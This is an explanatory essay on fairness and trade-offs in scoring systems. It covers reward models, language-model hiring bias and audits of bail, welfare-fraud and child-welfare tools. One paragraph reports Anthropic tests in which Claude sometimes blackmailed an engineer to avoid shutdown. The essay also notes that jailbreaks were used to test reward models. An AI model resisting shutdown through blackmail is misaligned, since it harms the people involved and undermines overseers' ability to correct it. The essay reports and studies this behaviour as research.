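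An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can try another, but is likely to be refused again if that lender uses the same score. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same model, and "outcome homogenisation" when the same people are refused everywhere as a result.

Suppose five lenders each refuse 10 per cent of the people who would repay. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five refuse only one good borrower in 100,000 (0.1 to the power of five). If they share a score and a threshold, all five refuse one good borrower in ten. Each lender makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so it can't detect the problem from its own error rate. Lenders that use different models trained on similar records would fall somewhere in between.

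Sharing a score does extra harm only when the score is wrong, since five accurate lenders would all refuse someone who would default. Shared mistakes can also last longer. If lenders use separate scores, a good borrower whom four of them refuse can still get a loan from the fifth, repay it and build a record that the others can see, but if a shared score is wrong about that borrower, all five refuse and no lender collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

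This arithmetic shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often people meet the same refusal everywhere. There is better evidence that a shared product can repeat one mistake on a large scale. The bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the care-management score at one hospital also appeared in the manufacturer's much larger set of patients.

A shared score could also help to break a self-confirming expectation. In the hiring example, breaking it required 41 per cent of employers to start accepting group B's unclear results at the same time, which separate firms would struggle to organise. A company whose score served half the employers could do this by changing one threshold. A company that served two-thirds could also create the disadvantage by changing the threshold the other way.

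## Values learned by language models from text and human preferences

Employers that screen applicants with the same language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, share a score in this way, although nobody fitted that model to their hiring records. The model gets its trade-offs first from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Its developers then adjust it using human preferences, often by asking people which of two answers is better.

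### From comparisons to a score

A reward model turns those comparisons into a score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, set out the standard method. If answers a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the method assumes that the chance of somebody preferring a is

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the exploded logit from the PROGRESA study with only two items to rank. Training fits the scores in the same way. If 73 of 100 people prefer a to b, the best-fitting score for a is higher than the score for b by ln(73/27), or about 1. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1 and 0 fit as well as 11 and 10. The developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

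When people compare answers, their choices imply how much a safety warning is worth relative to a worked example, even if they never decide this themselves. Say adding a worked example to an answer makes people prefer it 73 per cent of the time, and adding a warning makes them prefer it 60 per cent of the time. The example is then worth ln(73/27), or about 1 point, and the warning ln(60/40), or about 0.4, so one example is worth about two and a half warnings. People's choices set the weights for politeness, length and confidence in the same way.

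The mix of comparisons also affects these weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which people judged half the pairs of answers on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used for training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
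|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness data was no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data falls between models trained on either alone, and the proportions a developer chooses would affect how much helpfulness the chatbot loses in exchange for caution.

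### What pooling loses

A comparison records which answer somebody prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students.

In an invented example, 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20 per cent gain 20 units. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But users prefer the answer that mentions the grants in only 20 per cent of comparisons, so it scores about 1.4 points lower than the answer that omits them. The chatbot therefore learns not to mention the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons alone, however many there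 are.

When people compare every pair of three or more answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to either alternative, so A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. But B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so B gets the highest score. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also notes that a reward model can go against a majority like this.

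If C had not been among the answers, A would have won. The majority could also make A win by pretending to like B least, which would cut B's average to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives people who supply comparisons an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Developers can instead record who made each comparison. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few shared reward functions and a separate set of weights on them for each person. Developers can then see the disagreement, but they still need a rule for deciding what the chatbot should do about it.

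Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need people's identities. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the range is wide where people seem to disagree or apply different standards. One version ranked the harmful answer higher on 32.1 per cent of jailbreaks using average scores, but on only 13.4 per cent using the bottom of each range. Its rankings matched people's judgements of helpfulness 66.2 per cent of the time with either method. Using the bottom of the range makes sense for dangerous requests, but it also gives more weight to whoever objects to an answer.

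### Values left over from pretraining

A reward model's scores depend on more than human comparisons. Developers usually build a reward model by adjusting a pretrained language model to predict preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the choice of starting model affects the values reflected in the scores.

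Researchers examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preferences.

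The new study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It compared how models ranked 263 words from a list that experts had sorted into agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did when the question was about the best thing, and the pattern reversed when it was about the worst.

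The two families' rankings differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the underlying language models by measuring how likely a small Gemma model and a small Llama model were to answer with each word. The difference appeared in both the versions tuned to follow instructions and the original pretrained versions, before any preference training.

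They also compared larger models from the two families. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama does, the word's score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first part of the score keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. The second part is positive when Llama is more likely than Gemma to use the word. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger.

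Finally, the researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference to the gap, but more data narrowed it, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it.

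That number doesn't apply to every model. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, leaned even further towards communion, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close their gap with either of the others. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a training method designed to preserve the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

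Training an ordinary regression gives the same result from any starting weights. A reward model has far more weights than its comparisons can determine, so whatever the comparisons don't determine probably stays close to where pretraining put it. The study shows that a developer who picks a starting model for its performance is also choosing some of its values, but it used mostly one-word answers and doesn't identify which texts caused the difference.

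Anthropic tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where, for example, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it sometimes did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think the model fell back on patterns from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, when it faced unfamiliar situations. As evidence, they cite that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

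The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. Training the model to advise people facing their own dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of such examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and produced better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour.

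Anthropic's own tests of older Claude models suggest that training a model to copy good decisions is a weak way to teach it the values behind them. Training directly on cases like those in the test lowered the measured misbehaviour but did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits, so the test alone would have misled a developer.

### Language models as screeners

If language models simply repeated the history in their text, they would favour the applicants whom employers have favoured. Researchers test this by giving a model the same résumé under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models whether to offer applicants a phone interview for real American job adverts. The applicants in each of the 24,024 pairs differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name. The test was based on a field experiment in which large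 employers contacted applicants with typically White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names.

The table shows the gaps in percentage points for five of the models. Positive numbers favour White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
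| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White or male names. The others, all released in 2024 or later, either showed no clear gap or favoured Black and female names. The largest gaps were 3.0 points in favour of Black names, in a small Llama model, and 5.8 points in favour of female names, in Claude 3 Haiku.

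Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in pretraining text and then moved towards neutrality. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it, and the older generation consists of a single model. Selective labels can also reverse a bias, but through a different mechanism, which requires a model trained on the results of past decisions.

Other studies differ on the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 test with more than 360,000 résumés, leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. A 2024 study found that models that search for matching résumés favoured White names in 85 per cent of comparisons. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that the same kind of name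 could raise or lower the rating, depending on the model and the résumé.

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé and rated the women as more qualified, but recommended paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

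Besides different names and pronouns, the men's versions included words such as "decisive" and the women's included words such as "empathetic". With the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert. The adjectives therefore account for a good part of the gap.

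These results may differ because some tasks involve forecasting and others involve value judgments. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what somebody would earn, and models learn from text that describes a world in which women have earned less. Deciding whom to interview looks more like a moral choice, and developers train their models not to discriminate. None of these studies tested this explanation.

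History can still influence a language model, but an employer can't tell from history alone which applicants its screening tool will favour. It also can't rely on a simple instruction to be fair. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions stopped working once the prompts contained realistic details about the employer or job. The models then favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. A model biased in either direction treats identical applications differently, and human reviewers may not correct it. *Linguistic Triggers* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred some races, and they followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

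### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers have also tried to measure trade-offs in language models directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, made models choose between two outcomes at a time. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number that played much the same role as a reward model's score. The larger models' choices were very consistent. They formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1 per cent of the triples tested.

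To find an exchange rate between lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted this curve for each country:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Because ln(10) is 2.3, saving ten Americans has the same utility as saving one Japanese person. The researchers reported roughly this rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium quotes a larger figure from the same research, about twenty American lives for one Nigerian life.

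The formula can produce an extreme exchange rate from a modest preference. If the model's choices responded half as strongly to the number of lives, a would be 0.5, and the same difference of 2.3 in b would imply a rate of a hundred to one. An extreme rate can therefore mean that a model's choices strongly favour one nationality, or that they depend little on the number of lives.

The preferences a model expresses can also depend on the answers available. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for eleven countries with a scale that included "No preference", and GPT-4o chose that answer every time. When the option was removed, GPT-4o ranked the nationalities again. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to call two options equal or say that it depended, and such answers made up 48 to 100 per cent of their replies to direct questions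 about preferences.

Another objection is that the rankings may not affect anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found equally consistent rankings in seven newer models. These rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that had not been used to fit them. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Texts written in response to a direct appeal to do well won 77 per cent of comparisons.

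The ten-to-one ratio is therefore not reliable evidence of how GPT-4o values lives in general. But forced choices still matter for scoring systems, because a hospital or housing agency with one place and two applicants can't accept "no preference" as an answer. If it let a language model decide, a preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose could determine who gets the place.

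Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities were more similar to one another, and suggested that overlapping pretraining text was the reason. Agencies that used different models might therefore make many of the same choices.

### Feeding opinions back

Language models learn from what people write and prefer, and people increasingly get information and opinions from language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this feedback loop could make people's beliefs less varied and eventually entrench some of them, including false or harmful ones.

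In their mathematical model, a group of users and one language model try to estimate some fact. Each user keeps collecting evidence, tells the model what they believe and hears back a summary of everybody's beliefs. The users treat that summary as independent evidence, although their own opinions are already in it, so they count the same evidence again. The group is certain to miss the truth in the long run if

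(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the model trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the model. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.2, the left side is 4. Each trip from the users to the model and back then multiplies the weight of old opinions by four, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and soon counts for almost nothing. With trust at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, the echo fades, and the group finds the truth.

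Lock-in may not occur even with many users, because trust in each person may fall as the group grows. It is also less likely when users check facts elsewhere or models learn from sources other than human opinion. Moral questions may be more vulnerable because people can't settle them by measurement. Qiu and colleagues mention racism and support for slavery as harmful beliefs that a population could converge on.

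They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, along with an authority that summarised those opinions and reported them back. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group started in two camps and had almost completely converged after 200 rounds. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

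The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. A new version can also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks, and people who send more similar messages don't necessarily hold more similar beliefs.

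## Auditing the trade-offs in a score

Few organisations write down the trade-offs in their scores, so an auditor has to find them. If the score is a simple formula, reading its weights is a good start. Staff at St George's found the penalty for foreign names by looking at the program's rules.

### Reading the weights

Weights are easy to misread because their size depends on the units of the features, as with the college's interview marks. A tiny weight can still change scores a lot. An auditor can make weights comparable by multiplying each one by how much its feature typically varies from person to person.

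Individual weights can mislead when features are correlated. If defendants nearly always have as many court cases as arrests, a weight of 3 on arrests and 0 on court cases produces nearly the same scores as weights of 0 and 3, or 5 and −2. An auditor who saw the last pair could wrongly conclude that court cases count in a defendant's favour. Some training methods keep one of several overlapping features and set the others' weights to zero, so a zero weight doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to the score. It is safer to add up the contributions of related features and interpret the total.

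In many models, the effect of one feature also depends on the others. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a model that the city of Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person. Being a woman raised the risk score by 0.018 on average for people with children and by 0.022 for people without, so gender had no single weight that anyone could look up.

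### How equal weights produce unequal scores

A score gives a felony conviction the same weight for everybody, but convictions may be more common in one group than another. To see how the score affects a group, an auditor needs to combine each weight with how much the groups differ on that factor.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, show how to do this for bail. They compare people with the same true outcome, which here means defendants who would all commit misconduct if released, or who would all behave. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. A conditional disparity is the difference between groups in a feature among people with the same true outcome. If the score is a weighted sum of features, then

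gap in scores = the sum, over all features, of weight × conditional disparity

The formula holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The following invented example uses a score with two features to compare members of groups A and B who would behave identically if released.

| Feature | Weight | Group A | Group B | Conditional disparity | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
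| Felony conviction | 0.20 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | +0.020 |
| Aged over 40 | −0.10 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | −0.005 |

The contributions add up to 0.015, so members of group B score 1.5 percentage points higher than equally risky members of group A. Group B might have the extra convictions because police and prosecutors pursued its members more readily. These convictions raise the group's scores in proportion to the weight on convictions, and its higher average age offsets a quarter of that increase.

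The court can also use the formula to remove the gap, by subtracting each conditional disparity from the features of group B's members before training. A member with a conviction then counts as 0.9 instead of 1, and a member without one counts as −0.1 instead of 0. This makes every conditional disparity zero, so the gap is zero whatever the trained weights are.

The court subtracts only the conditional disparity, since subtracting the overall disparity would overcorrect. Suppose the overall difference in conviction rates is 13 percentage points, partly because group B contains more people who would commit misconduct. Subtracting 0.13 would put group B 3 points below group A among equally risky people, so the score would favour group B.

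Arnold and colleagues also tried two alternatives. One leaves the features unchanged but chooses weights so that their contributions to the gap cancel out. The other trains the model as usual and subtracts the gap, 0.015 in the example, from the final score of everyone in group B.

### What lenient judges reveal

All of this requires the true outcome for every defendant, but courts don't know how the people they jailed would have behaved if released. Arnold and colleagues addressed this problem using records of 567,687 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released 72 per cent of defendants. Some judges release far more people than others, and the city's courts assign bail judges by rota, so which judge a defendant faces is close to random.

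A judge who released everyone would solve the problem, because her defendants would be a random sample with no missing outcomes. No judge does this, but some release 85 per cent or more. Suppose judges who release 60 per cent of defendants see misconduct from 26 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 80 per cent see it from 30 per cent. Extending the line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 34 per cent. The researchers made the same kind of estimate for a small set of other averages, such as the share of defendants who have a felony conviction and would commit misconduct if released. Those averages are enough to calculate every conditional disparity.

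The method assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release, and that the pattern continues beyond the most lenient judge. The second assumption matters most, because nobody can observe the pattern beyond that point. The method doesn't assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would.

Arnold and colleagues first trained a conventional model on released defendants. It used twelve features common in bail scores, such as age, current charge and past convictions, but did not use race. The model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points, or 8 per cent, higher than white defendants with the same true outcome. Nearly all the features contributed to the gap. If a court had used the model to detain as many people as New York's judges did, it would have released about 5 per cent fewer Black defendants than equally risky white ones.

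The corrected model removed the gap and had a squared error 12.1 per cent lower than the conventional model. The extra accuracy came from estimating the missing outcomes, which on its own cut the error by about 12.5 per cent and left the gap almost unchanged. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly. The researchers call the overall result a rare "free lunch", but a court that already had complete outcomes would still face a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, though a small one in this case.

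The size of the gap also depends on what counts as misconduct. It was 1.1 percentage points when the model predicted only missed court dates and 2.4 points when it predicted only new arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some defendants with the same "true outcome" behaved differently, and the real gap could be larger than 2.5 points.

Courts might not be allowed to use the correction, because it treats a conviction differently according to the defendant's race. American law restricts such explicit use of race, which lawyers call disparate treatment. The uncorrected model may also be unlawful, because its average scores differ by race among equally risky defendants. Arnold and colleagues say the legal standing of their corrected models is unclear.

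### Outcome tests

An auditor who can't obtain the weights may still compare outcomes for people with similar scores. If borrowers from two groups with the same score repay at the same rate, the score is calibrated for both. Auditors may also compare repayment rates among all approved borrowers. Both tests need only scores and outcomes, but they can give misleading results.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 0.8 chance of repaying. Applicants in group A have a chance of either 0.95 or 0.7, and applicants in group B have a chance of either 0.85 or 0.7. Approved borrowers repay 95 per cent of the time in group A and 85 per cent in group B, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone. An auditor who compared these rates might wrongly conclude that the lender went easier on group B. The repayment rate of people who only just qualified would be better evidence of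 the lender's standard, though there may be few of them.

Calibration can also hide discrimination. Suppose half of another group have a 0.9 chance of repaying and half have a 0.5 chance. A lender could tell them apart by income, but ignores it and scores everyone in the group 0.7 because of where they live. The score is perfectly calibrated, since 70 per cent of the group would repay. But nobody reaches the 0.8 cutoff, so the lender refuses the whole group, including the half with a 0.9 chance of repaying. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) connects this method with redlining, the historical practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, and points out that scores and outcomes alone can't reveal it.

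Outcome tests also don't check whether the label is a good measure. A test that used spending as the outcome would have found little wrong with the care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

### Fairness measures that conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates, and both claims were accurate.

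Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how that is possible. For any group, write

- p for the share who reoffend, called the base rate
- PPV for the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend
- FNR for the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low-risk
- FPR for the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rates high-risk

Simple counting then gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

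In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If, in both groups, 60 per cent of the people rated high-risk reoffended and the score missed 30 per cent of reoffenders, the false positive rate would be 49 per cent for Black defendants and 30 per cent for white defendants. The error rates in her data still differed when she raised the cutoff for "high risk", which some critics said ProPublica had set too low.

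*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. It considers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of reoffenders is the same in both groups, and the average score of non-reoffenders is also the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

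The proof is short. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in two groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to estimates made by human judges as well as by computers.

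An auditor therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on who is asking and what the score is for. A judge who wants to know what a score of 0.6 means needs the score to be calibrated. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The correction for New York's bail scores equalises average scores among people with the same true outcome, so the corrected model will usually fail some other test. If a high-risk rating brings extra support instead of a harsher penalty, a group with more false positives may receive more help.

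### Comparing a score with its alternatives

A gap between groups may be unavoidable on the chosen measure, or it may exist because the organisation picked a poor model. To tell which, an auditor has to know what other models could have achieved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proposes a way to work this out when some outcomes are missing.

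An audit can describe each possible decision rule by three numbers: its error rate in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups on a measure of fairness. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves one of these numbers without worsening another. An organisation whose rule is off the frontier could lower a group's error rate or narrow the gap without worsening the other numbers.

Missing outcomes make the error rates uncertain, so the method tests every way those outcomes could have turned out. If the current rule is off the frontier in every case, the method constructs a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes were.

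Suppose a lender has equal numbers of two types of applicant, X and Y, and all the figures are the same in the two groups being compared. The lender currently lends to Y and refuses X. It has outcomes from an earlier period for 90 of every 100 applicants of each type, and 60 Xs and 40 Ys repaid. Depending on the ten missing outcomes, between 60 and 70 of every 100 Xs would repay, and between 40 and 50 of every 100 Ys. Lending to X instead of Y is therefore certain to reduce errors, and each group gets as many loans as before. If the records covered only 50 of every 100 applicants of each type, and 33 Xs and 22 Ys had repaid, the ranges would be 33 to 83 and 22 to 72. Because these ranges overlap, the lender couldn't tell which rule was better.

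This version of the method measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by comparing the groups' approval rates. If the auditor can assume that outcomes are missing at random, they can also use other measures and test statistically whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. That assumption fails when loan officers or judges acted on impressions they didn't record. The draft of October 2026 doesn't apply the method to real data, so we don't yet know how often the ranges will be narrow enough to settle a dispute.

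### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

An auditor who can run a model can test it without understanding its formula. In a paired test, the auditor enters the same record twice, changing one feature the second time, and compares the scores. Researchers tested language models as résumé screeners this way, by changing the names on the résumés.

Braun and colleagues, who worked on the investigation for the news organisation Lighthouse Reports, used paired tests on the Rotterdam model. From 2017 to 2021, the city used successive versions to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk, and on average investigated about the top 1,000 each year. Some investigations included home visits, where officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

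The journalists made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and ran both through the model. They repeated this for the other inputs. They also compared real groups as they appeared in the data, and the two methods gave different results.

| Comparison | People as they were | Only this input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' over-representation among people flagged | almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
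| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |
| Chance of a flag after not passing the Dutch language requirement, relative to passing | almost 2 times | more than 1.5 times |

Parents were more likely to be flagged mostly because of other traits associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. For women, the other inputs hid part of the penalty. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would have exaggerated the problem for parents or missed much of the problem for women.

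When the journalists changed all the language inputs together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. When they edited every record to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they edited every record to describe a single Dutch man. Age had the largest effect of any input, and younger people scored higher, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

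These tests can't show whether the groups committed fraud at different rates, because the city withheld the results of its investigations. Changing one input can also produce unlikely profiles, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. But the model had little benefit to weigh against the differences it made between groups. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection.

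Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and now considers the language inputs an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The city's code included a test for over-represented groups, but officials never ran it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city paused the model after government-backed auditors found that some of its data could produce biased results and that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them.

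### Allegheny County's child-welfare score

The audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool found an important trade-off outside the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a Pennsylvania hotline whose staff have used the tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The tool turns each child's predicted chance of removal from home into a score from 1 to 20.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, obtained the tool's weights and data from the county. Its *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) explains that the model scores each child, but staff see only one result per household, based largely on the highest-scoring child. A household counts as high-risk if anyone in it scores at least 18 and it includes a child under 16.

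About 15 per cent of individual scores are that high. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.85³) of including at least one such score. Siblings' scores are related, so the true figure is lower, but taking the highest score still raises household scores, and it raises them more for Black households. Individual scores had similar distributions for Black and non-Black people except at the two extremes, but 33 per cent of Black households would have counted as high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. Household size didn't explain the difference. Nobody could have found this by reading the weights, and the developers had generally reported the tool's accuracy for individual children.

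The ACLU then retrained the model without some of the disputed features. One was whether anyone in the household had ever been on juvenile probation, which applied to 27 per cent of referrals involving Black households and 9 per cent of others. The developers measured accuracy by how often the model ranked a child who was later removed above a child who wasn't. Without the juvenile probation data, accuracy fell from 0.739 to 0.737. The effect was equally small when the ACLU removed every feature that recorded whether someone had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits.

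Removing mental-health data also made little difference to accuracy, but those data could change a family's score substantially. The auditors found pairs of people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services. The person whose record showed such use scored up to three points higher.

The county was therefore accepting large group differences in some features for a tiny gain in accuracy. However, dropping those features would have left most of the disparity in the tool's recommendations. In referrals with five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others. Without the "ever" features, the gap narrowed only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

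The audit compared groups without holding the true outcome fixed, so it didn't measure conditional disparities. Holding it fixed would be very hard here, because the county has no complete record of which children suffered neglect, and removal from home is an official decision that the score can influence.

The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published. The county defended the disability-related data to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), saying that they help predict removal and that it knew of no concerns about them from earlier evaluations or community feedback. It declined to answer detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms, according to ABC 17 News. The county had consulted outsiders while developing the tool, but *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) lists the external stakeholders named in an official evaluation as staff, service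 providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, and does not mention families.

In a later review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) argued that the tool reduces racial disparities. Among the highest-risk referrals, the gap between the shares of Black and White children whom staff chose to investigate fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. This comparison covers children with similar scores, so it would not reveal whether the tool scored Black families too high. The review also cites stronger evidence from two studies, which estimate that the tool reduced the overall gap in investigation rates by 32 and 46 per cent.

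The county and the ACLU may both be right. The county compares staff who have the score with staff who don't, while the ACLU compares the score with other versions the county could have built. A tool can improve on unaided staff and still be less fair than an alternative that is almost as accurate.

### Who can compel an audit

Both audits depended heavily on cooperation. Allegheny County supplied its data on request. Rotterdam handed over its model after records requests and months of negotiation, and of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, it was the only one to grant such access. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own fraud model for bias.

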